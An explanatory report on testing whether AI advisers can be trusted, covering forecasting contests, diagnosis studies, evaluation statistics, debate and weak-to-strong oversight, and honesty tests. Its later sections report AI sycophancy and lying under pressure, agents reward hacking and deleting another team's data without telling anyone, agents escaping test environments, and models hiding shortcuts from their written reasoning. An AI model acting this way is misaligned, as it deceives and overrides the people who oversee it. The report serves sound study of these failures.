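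The human side of this comparison is weak because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores using estimates of how hard each question was, but it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

The superforecasters' record also covers only 57 market questions, compared with 521 dataset questions, although each group counts for half of the total, according to *The copier line*. Market questions test judgement better because they more often concern one-off events, while computers have an obvious advantage in looking up the statistics that help with dataset questions. Cassi's system now ranks above the superforecasters on market questions too. But according to *The copier line*, ForecastBench measures how hard a market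 question was by how far the market price was from the outcome on the day forecasts were due. The scores therefore show how a system compares with a market, and are less useful to a government for judging how the system handles questions that have no market.

Each season, the forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament in which developers enter AI bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. The latest report, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), found that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero is a tie. With a p-value of 0.935, that lead is not statistically distinguishable from a tie. The professionals had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they won by 1.25, answering 99 of the season's 297 questions (Wilson, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is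 Nearly Gone*, 2026).

The summer tie applies only to the best bots working as a team. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. A ministry that buys an average forecasting bot shouldn't expect the results of the top ten bots.

Bots have also done well in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, with the summer Metaculus Cup still running, a bot was leading with 661 points to the runner-up's 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, a view de Neufville has since given up.

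Together, these contests give good evidence that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on clearly worded questions whose answers become known within months. A minister could reasonably give such a system's forecast of next quarter's inflation as much weight as an expert panel's. The contests give much weaker evidence about questions that take decades to settle or that nobody can word precisely.

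### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

"Statistically indistinguishable" can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or that the contest was too short to show which is better. A simple calculation helps to tell these two cases apart.

Suppose an AI and a panel of experts answer the same questions. On each question, subtract the AI's Brier score from the experts'. Say these differences average 0.01 in the AI's favour and have a standard deviation of 0.15, which means that they vary a lot from one question to the next. With n questions, the 95% interval for the true average difference is roughly

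0.01 ± 1.96 × 0.15 / √n

The interval excludes zero once the part after the ± is smaller than 0.01. That requires n to be more than (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)², or about 860 questions.

With 99 questions, the interval would extend about 0.03 either side of the average, which is three times the gap. With 57 questions, it would extend almost 0.04.

Even 860 questions are too few to detect the advantage reliably. If the AI's true advantage is exactly 0.01, luck will make the measured advantage smaller than that in about half of all contests, and the interval will then include zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, organisers would need about 1,760 questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Forecasts on ten questions about the same election may all be wrong together, so those questions provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

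Even a contest long enough to confirm a gap of 0.01 in Brier scores doesn't show whose forecasts are better to act on. In the previous section, Bob's Brier score was better than the farmer's by about that much, but his forecasts still lost the farmer $200.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

In medicine too, a biopsy or the course of an illness often reveals what was wrong. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The AI and a group of generalist physicians had to work through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering medical tests. Many earlier evaluations had given an AI all the facts of a case and a list of possible answers. The study's approach is a better test of judgement, because a doctor has to decide what to find out as well as what it means.

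Microsoft AI (2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, gives results for two sets of cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could consult reference materials on the very hard cases, so the AI's advantage wasn't just a better memory for textbooks. On the emergency cases, which matter more to most patients, the gap was smaller but still very large, and the AI got one in five wrong.

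These are big differences, and they deserve to be taken seriously even though Microsoft ran the study on its own product. But a simulated case leaves out a lot of what doctors do. Real patients forget things, play down their drinking, or describe chest pain as stomach pain. In a simulation, someone has already written up the patient's case and decided which details to include. A doctor in the room may also notice that the patient looks grey and is struggling to breathe.

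The very hard cases are unrepresentative in another way. Journals publish instructive cases, which usually have a definite and surprising answer, but most people who see a doctor about a headache have nothing seriously wrong. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 such patients have a dangerous condition, and an AI catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will frighten about 50 people who don't have the condition, and perhaps send them for risky tests. The AI would still get a perfect score on an exam made up only of the 10 sick patients.

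The physicians' 36% is also hard to apply to a hospital, where a generalist with a case this difficult would normally call a specialist. The usual alternative to the AI is therefore a team of doctors.

Finally, a correct diagnosis is only useful if it leads to better treatment. To learn whether patients do better with the AI, researchers would have to follow real patients, some whose doctors used it and some whose doctors didn't. The result would depend partly on how doctors respond to the AI's advice, which is a separate problem from whether its diagnoses are correct.

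### Leaked answers and selected questions

An AI can score well on a test because it has already seen the answers. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including many published exams, journal articles and solved problems. To judge a result on published cases, readers need to know how many of the cases appeared after the model's training data ended, and whether the model could search the internet during the test.

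The safest approach is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet, which is a major attraction of forecasting contests. Epoch AI points out that an AI can't have seen the answers to ForecastBench's questions, because the outcomes don't exist when it makes its forecasts. Asking an AI to "predict" events from two years ago is much less convincing, since it may have come across some trace of the outcome.

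First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes another solution, in which mathematicians submitted problems that they had solved but not published. The organisers chose ten and gave each AI system one attempt at each. About thirty expert referees marked the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The design is limited because the organisers accepted only problems with proofs of at most 12 pages, and ten problems are too few to separate systems of similar ability.

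A record can also mislead when someone has chosen which results to show. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander reports meeting a founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believed the story. But even if it is true, a customer would want to know how many similar bots started with $35 and lost it, since the makers of those bots don't talk about them at conferences.

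Public leaderboards have a milder version of the same problem. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who warns that, with enough attempts, some AI will pass the human mark by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose twenty systems are as good as the experts, and each has a 5% chance of looking significantly better through luck. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. In practice, similar systems tend to be lucky on the same questions, which lowers the chance.

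A government that commissions its own test can avoid most selective reporting by fixing the questions, the scoring rule and the list of systems in advance, then publishing every result. It should also choose questions that resemble the ones it will ask. If a foreign ministry tests an AI on sport and share prices because those questions are easy to score, it will learn very little about how well the AI judges questions about ceasefires.

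### Getting it right every time

In most tests, an AI answers each question once. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested whether AI models answer correctly again and again. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, based on ones that some model had previously got wrong, and gave them to 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they got credit only for being right consistently, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question.

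Suppose an AI gets 97% of answers right on one try. If it always fails on the same 3% of questions, it would still score 97% when required to answer each question correctly five times in a row. If it instead has a 3% chance of slipping each time it answers any question, it would get all five right on only 0.97^5, or about 86%, of the questions. The large drop in the exam suggests that many of the models' errors were slips on questions they could usually answer.

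Consistent failures on the same questions are in some ways easier to deal with than occasional errors, because testers can find the weak area and warn people about it. Kelly and colleagues found one such area, visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text. But a minister can't use a list of weak areas to spot an occasional error on a question the AI usually gets right.

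The minister's staff can check for one-off errors by asking the question several times, in fresh conversations and in different words. If an AI puts the chance that a ceasefire holds at 90%, then 55%, then 85%, the minister shouldn't plan around the 90%. If it gives nearly the same answer each time, the staff can rule out a one-off error, but not a mistake the AI makes every time.

### Rare disasters

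An AI that passes 300 safety-critical test cases without a failure could still have a true failure rate close to 1%. If the rate were 1%, the AI would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 independent cases, so the test can't rule out rates just below 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. If a health service then used the AI for 100,000 patients a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a year.

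After n cases without a failure, an AI's failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. So to show that an AI fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure, and to show that it fails less than once in a million, they need about three million.

The same difficulty arises with an AI's most confident forecasts. Suppose it says that each of 300 projects is 99% likely to be safe. If it is well calibrated, about 3 will go wrong. If each project is really only 98% likely to be safe, about 6 will, which means twice as many disasters. But when 6 failures are expected, there can easily be only 3 by chance, so even 300 settled cases would leave a government unsure whether to believe the AI's "99%".

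These calculations also depend on the test cases being a fair sample of what the AI will face later. Results from calm weeks are weak evidence of how an AI would advise during a war. For a new and dangerous technology, there may be no past cases to test on.

Testers can learn more from each case by deliberately trying to make the AI fail, using misleading documents, strange requests and situations where other systems have failed. This exposes an unsafe AI much faster. But if the AI passes, they can't use the 3/n rule to work out a failure rate, because they don't know how often such situations will come up in real life.

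## Extending trust to questions nobody can check

Forecasting contests and diagnostic exams work because somebody eventually learns the answers. If a government asks an AI for a twenty-year strategy towards a hostile neighbour, events won't show in time whether the strategy was good, so the best available check is for experts to read it and judge it. Researchers have proposed several ways to build trust in AI on such questions, all of which start with questions that people can check and then try to find out how far the good results extend.

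### When checking takes as long as doing

A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that strategy and conceptual research often lack this advantage. Checking a project that would take people several years might also take years, or at least many months. A reader can quickly spot a wrong date in a strategy paper, but to find out whether the paper missed a better option, they have to look for one, which is most of the original work.

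More effort may not settle these questions either. Greenblatt notes that in philosophy, people can't reach a highly accurate answer just by spending much longer on the question.

Raters' mistakes can affect an AI's training as well as its testing. Developers often train an AI by rewarding it for answers that people rate highly. If the raters consistently make the same mistake, the AI may learn it. For example, if foreign-policy experts overrate bold plans, an AI trained on their ratings will tend to propose bold plans, and the same experts will then praise its judgement.

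### Greenblatt's tests

Greenblatt proposes several tests for AI systems that do this kind of work. The tests rely on the AI not scheming, since an AI with hidden aims could behave well just to pass them.

One test uses a field that people have already worked out. Greenblatt mentions string theory, which has been researched heavily. Developers keep the field's later discoveries out of the training data, start the AI from the subject's confused early state, and see whether it makes sensible progress. If they can't filter the data well enough, they could train a new model only on text from before the discoveries. Greenblatt expects this approach to allow the most thorough testing, but success in physics is weaker evidence about strategic decisions, which are harder to test with historical examples.

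Unpublished research avoids the filtering problem. MIRI and CLR, two organisations that study risks from AI, have conceptual research they never released, and testers could see whether an AI reproduces or improves on it. Agreement would show that the AI can reason like those researchers, but not that they were right.

Testers could also give the AI a long trial project. Suppose a government plans to let an AI run a programme for five months, and the AI works 50 times as fast as a person. It would do about 21 years of one person's work. A one-month trial would cover about four years of work, so testers would need to extrapolate only by a factor of five. But they would still have to judge what the AI produced, and four years of strategy work could take years to check. Greenblatt considers this a bigger difficulty than the length of the project.

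In the most informative test, developers deliberately weaken the supervision. They choose questions that experts can check properly in a week, then train one copy of an AI with supervisors who spend ten minutes on each answer and another with supervisors who spend a day. The experts then check both copies' answers properly. If the ten-minute copy does almost as well as the other, its good behaviour extends well beyond what its supervisors could see. If its answers look fine after ten minutes but the week-long check finds serious flaws, developers should expect similar hidden flaws when they train an AI on questions that experts can't settle even in a week.

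Greenblatt would like a graph showing how performance depends on the quality of supervision, the length of the tasks and how hard they are to check, but doesn't expect the results to be that tidy. Developers can also spoil the tests by adjusting the AI until it passes. To detect this, they can keep a second, sufficiently different set of tests and see whether the AI improves on those too.

### Models that have never seen the future

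Researchers can soon check a short-range forecast, but they would have to wait until 2050 to check a forecast for that year. Forethought suggests training competent models without any data from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. Researchers could then ask the models to forecast events that have already happened and see which kinds of reasoning work best over long periods.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model they trained on books, newspapers, patents and other English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. The average improbability increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world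 war and describe a 2026 of steamships and railways.

The model can still be useful for research despite bad forecasts like these, as long as some methods of reasoning bring it closer to the truth than others. Leaks of later facts into its training data are a bigger problem. An earlier version of talkie could identify the US president in 1936 and the laws he had signed, and the current one contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. These facts can get in through wrongly dated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues also found that modern text-recognition software sometimes inserted modern facts while transcribing old pages.

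It is hard to show that a model has no leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and treats correct answers about events after the cutoff as signs of a leak. This works only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, because a model that recalled nothing would also pass. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, measured models' surprise at year-by-year histories compiled later. Surprise rose for later years, but it also rose in a model whose training data included one of those histories, so the rise doesn't prove that the cutoff worked.

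The amount of old text available also limits how capable the models can be. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect enough to match the original ChatGPT, which is far weaker than the systems governments now consult. The models can also be tested on only one history. Many forecasts made in 1930 about the following thirty years would have been right or wrong together, depending on whether the forecaster expected another world war. Even a thousand questions about that period may therefore provide only a few independent tests of long-range judgement.

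### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that AI systems could help people check answers by arguing with each other. In its basic form, debate works like this:

1. Two equally capable AI systems receive a question and defend different answers.
2. Each gives its case, then reads the other's and points out the flaws.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, a judge who knows less than the debaters reads the transcript and picks a winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI.
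4. If developers are using debate for training, they reward the winner.

The hope behind debate is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. A minister can't check a 200-page strategy, but if one debater objects that the whole plan depends on the neighbouring country running out of fuel in two weeks, the minister's staff can check that objection.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage the judge couldn't see, while Zachary Kenton and colleagues found little or no gain when the judge could see everything. This suggests that some of debate's early success came from debaters quoting useful evidence. With a strategy question, the judge may have all the documents and still be unable to tell whether the reasoning is sound.

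In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this harder case with programming and logic problems. One AI proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. For three of five pairs of models, debate raised the judge's score for recognising both right and wrong solutions by 14 to 16 points out of 100 compared with consultancy. It made no clear difference for the other two pairs. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for questions that a computer can't check.

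#### Judges with strong opinions

People often come to political and strategic questions with firm views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, using human judges who already had opinions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. Those with mainstream beliefs benefited most, and their accuracy improved by 15.2%.

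*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, and about half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers also tested AI models as judges.

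| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for individual people is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because they started below 50% accuracy and tossing a coin would on average have raised them to 50%. After reading arguments from one of the best AI models of its time, they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The results for AI judges are worrying in a different way, because developers who want to supervise millions of answers will need AI to do most of the judging.

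Carro and colleagues also tested something close to what a government needs, by having some participants read a debate about one statement and then answer a different question on the same topic. These participants got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% before reading the debate. The researchers describe this as the benefit transferring to related questions, but the result wasn't statistically distinguishable from guessing.

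#### Training with debate

Debate may be more useful for training AI than for helping a judge decide a particular question. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to monitor the training. When they rewarded the model only for convincing the judge, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. They then added a critic and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

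The two-point gain matters less than accuracy holding up afterwards as training continued. On strategy questions, developers couldn't see accuracy falling, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They found workable word limits by trial and error, using the correct answers to see what was going wrong.

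Debate could also fail if the two AI systems cooperate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that more capable judges did better, even against very persuasive debaters, but warned that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. The usual test questions are also not much like the important ones. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) points out that many oversight experiments have used material such as school maths problems and short stories.

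### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong generalisation is based on the idea that a capable AI may already have the relevant knowledge, so imperfect supervision only has to bring it out. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training a large model on a much smaller model's answers, including the mistakes. The small model stands in for people, and the large one for an AI that knows more than they do.

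Researchers measure the result by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

gap recovered = (strong model with weak teacher − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct answers − weak teacher)

Suppose a weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and a strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model gets 70% after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered half the gap. A model that only copied its teacher would recover none of it. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap after learning from a GPT-2-level model.

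A student can do better than its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are scattered. A student with a feel for arithmetic will still learn the right rule from a teacher who marks a few sums wrong at random, but may learn the mistake from a teacher who always forgets to carry the one. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which the student improves at first, then gets stuck at a level that depends on the teacher's bias. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also notes that too many examples from the weak teacher can eventually destroy the student's gain.

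This is a problem for strategy and ethics, where people's mistakes are often systematic. An AI trained on human writing may also learn human mistakes unusually easily, because it has already seen so many examples of them.

In a recent paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents, which recovered 97% in five days at a cost of about $18,000.

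Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. Their second-best method worked in maths but worsened results in coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it did not significantly improve results.

The strong model learned only from a weak teacher, but the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see how each scored against the correct answers. Nobody could score twenty-year strategies this way. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick it without using the teacher. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result, but the same trick would be much harder to spot on questions with no known answers.

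### Arguments that work only for the truth

Tom Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) suggests testing types of argument instead of whole advisers. Some techniques, such as flattery, may persuade people of false things almost as easily as true ones. Davidson calls these symmetric. Asymmetric techniques, such as a calculation that readers can repeat for themselves, work much better for true conclusions. Davidson's proposal for telling them apart has four steps:

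1. In a secure environment, developers train a "persuader" AI to convince people of statements that the developers know to be true or false. It may use any technique that works.
2. An "analyser" AI studies the conversations and describes the techniques in terms that people can understand.
3. Developers train a more limited "detector" AI to recognise those techniques, and people check samples of its work.
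4. The persuader tries again against people who have the detector's help, and the developers repeat the process until it stops finding new tricks.

Davidson expects the persuader to eventually use asymmetric arguments whenever it defends a true statement, because the detector will count them as evidence that the statement is true. Developers could then train AI advisers to prefer such arguments, and give the detector to the advisers' users.

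The results could be useful even to someone who can't check an adviser's conclusion. Suppose people use a certain kind of argument to defend false claims three times as often as true ones. A minister who thought a claim was 50% likely, and then heard only that kind of argument for it, should lower the estimate to 25%. This assumes that the three-to-one ratio, which came from checkable claims, also holds for the minister's question. Forethought wants findings simple enough for people to understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work badly", partly so that people can judge whether a finding still applies in a new area.

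Davidson acknowledges several limits. The method won't work for superintelligent AI, and it can miss techniques that people can't understand or that work only in particular situations. It also can't detect some kinds of omission, such as never mentioning anything good about a group the AI wants to undermine. And if the persuader discovers powerful new ways to manipulate people, those methods might leak before anyone has a defence.

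### Does success on checkable questions carry over?

Finnveden is optimistic that people can find ways of reasoning that work where answers are known, then apply them where they aren't. The best argument for this is that questions people can check often require much the same thinking as questions they can't. To judge whether a ceasefire will last six months, an adviser has to consider what each side wants, how similar ceasefires ended and who might sabotage this one. To judge whether it will last ten years, the adviser has to consider many of the same things. An AI that judged hundreds of six-month questions well would probably have at least some insight into the ten-year one.

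The best argument against extending trust to questions nobody can check is that two very different AI systems could pass every test. One gives the answer most likely to be true, while the other gives the answer most likely to satisfy the best check people could carry out. On checkable questions, a good enough check makes these answers the same. The answers differ only on questions people can't check, so a longer record on checkable questions doesn't help tell the two systems apart.

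Weakened supervision partly answers this objection. If an AI learned from ten-minute checks and its answers survive a week of expert scrutiny, it has learned to do more than satisfy ten-minute checks. But it may still have learned only to satisfy the most thorough check anyone might make. Greenblatt recognises this possibility and suggests looking at the AI's internal reasoning, or misleading it about what the testers can check and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

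Success on checkable questions supports trust on uncheckable ones, but less so the more those questions differ from the ones in the tests. Failure is more informative. If an AI's answers get much worse as soon as its supervisors have less time, a government has good reason not to rely on it where supervisors can hardly check anything.

A government can measure part of this decline. Suppose an AI forecasts far better than officials one month ahead, somewhat better six months ahead, and only slightly better two years ahead. The minister who was 95% confident that the AI was better placed to judge a ceasefire over the next few months might be only 60% confident about the next ten years. In Bokros's weighted average, the AI's forecast would then count for 60% instead of 95%. The 60% is a judgement that nobody can check for ten years, but the minister can at least base it on a measured trend.

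## Testing whether an AI says what it believes

Even an AI that forecasts well might work out a good answer and report a different one, and its record on settled questions may not reveal this. So researchers test honesty separately from competence.

In these tests, an AI's "belief" is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the conversation pushes it towards another.

### Four causes of the same wrong answer

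Suppose a government asks its AI adviser how likely a proposed new model is to escape human control. The adviser answers 1%, but the evidence supports 10%. This could happen in at least four ways.

- **Honest error:** the adviser believes the 1%, perhaps because it overlooked a weakness in the containment software.
- **Sycophancy:** its own estimate is 10%, but the minister has mentioned that the prime minister wants the project approved.
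- **Cheating for a good grade:** the ministry told it to read 400 test reports first. It read 30 and wrote a summary that looks thorough, because summaries like that earned high marks in training.
- **Scheming:** the adviser wants the new model to exist for reasons of its own, and expects that an answer of 10% would stop the project.

The minister sees the same 1% in each case, but each failure needs a different remedy. New evidence may correct an honest error, but it won't help with a sycophantic adviser, which already has the right estimate. Closer checking would expose an adviser that hadn't read the reports, but a scheming adviser may behave perfectly whenever it expects a check.

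### Sycophancy

Sycophancy comes partly from training on human ratings, because people often prefer agreement to accuracy.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) measured what 14 models do when a user pushes back. Each model answered 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history. The researchers then sent scripted objections that contained no new facts, such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of the 32,340 replies, softened it in 18% and dropped it in 15%. In a few replies, they replaced it with a different claim.

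GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The study didn't score whether the first answers were right, and an objection can lead a model to notice a real mistake. But a model that drops 40% of its claims just because someone disagreed would be of little use in advising a minister.

The models' politeness was a poor guide to whether they had changed their claims. They validated the user, for example with praise or an apology, in 85% of replies. Even when they explicitly apologised, they kept the original claim 59% of the time. An AI adviser that praises a minister for questioning its estimate may not have changed the estimate, so the minister should ask for the current figure.

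An AI model sorted these replies into categories whose boundaries are unclear. Two human experts who labelled a sample agreed on what had happened to the claim only 69% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

Flattery also affects the people who receive it. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, participants who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more certain they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the AI more. So a ministry can't detect flattery by asking staff how good their AI adviser's advice is.

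A better method is to submit the same file in two separate conversations, one with an official who favours the project and one with an official who opposes it. Suppose the adviser puts the risk at 3% for the supporter and 12% for the opponent. If the gap persists over many repetitions, the adviser is responding to who is asking. This test doesn't require anyone to know the true risk, so it also works on questions nobody can check. It could miss an adviser that ignores what the official says but has learned the government's preference from the news.

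### Telling a lie from a mistake

When an AI gives a false answer, it may simply not know better. In 2025, Richard Ren and colleagues published a test called MASK that separates lying from ignorance. It works like this:

1. Testers ask the model a question in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. For example, it may be answering customers for a company whose product has a known fault.
2. In separate conversations without that pressure, they ask about the same fact in neutral ways. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
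3. They compare what the model stated under pressure with its belief. If the two conflict, the model lied.
4. They compare the belief with the correct answer, which gives a separate score for accuracy.

Suppose the true risk of some event is 10%. An AI adviser that believes the risk is 1%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. An adviser that believes 10% and says 1% is lying. An adviser that believes 1% but says 10% to please a worried minister is also lying, although its answer happens to be right. A government needs the true answer to check accuracy, but it can test for lying by comparing what the adviser says with what it believes, even on questions that nobody can settle.

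Ren and colleagues found that leading models often lied under pressure, including models that did well on ordinary tests of truthfulness. Larger models knew more but weren't more honest. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the scores don't describe current systems. But the pattern is a good reason to test each new model's honesty instead of assuming that honesty improves with ability.

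Many of the test's situations ask a model to represent somebody, so they test whether it will lie on a client's behalf. A government using an AI adviser is more worried that the adviser will lie to it, so it should add situations that test for this. For instance, it could tell the adviser that a pessimistic answer will lead the ministry to switch to a competitor.

The test also misses misleading omissions. Its neutral questions reveal what a model believes only if the model has no reason to lie when answering them, and a scheming model might give the same false answer every time.

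### Cheating for a good grade

An AI is reward hacking when it gets a good score without properly doing the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, do this across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

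The results in early December 2026 included these:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test can easily distinguish a model that cheats in 4% of runs from one that cheats in half of them, but it is much less useful for ranking the best models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

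A low rate of cheating on one test may not carry over to other tasks or versions of a model. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios. Two months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, on simulated cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks.

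Cheating also makes AI systems look more capable than they are. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured the effect for 22 models on a cybersecurity test. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions.

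Telling the models not to cheat helped. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to. A ministry should tell its AI adviser not to cheat, but still check a sample of its work.

Agents have misbehaved outside simulations too, and OpenAI has published a series of cases involving its own agents. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* on a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised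 actions online.

These agents were carrying out tasks rather than advising ministers, but an AI adviser that searches files, runs calculations and writes a report has many similar opportunities to skip work and hide that it did so.

A ministry might have a team of agents assess the new model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating spreads within such teams. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Since seeing a cheat can be enough to spread it, the ministry should remove rejected work from the team's shared record, as well as marking it as rejected.

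### Evidence from written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can reveal a motive that the final answer hides. If an AI adviser writes that the minister will want a low number, then lowers its estimate, anyone who reads the reasoning can see why.

But the reasoning a model writes out may omit what influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the correct answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. So an incriminating passage in the reasoning is strong evidence of a problem, but finding none is much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

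Training can make a model less open about what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unconnected with any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

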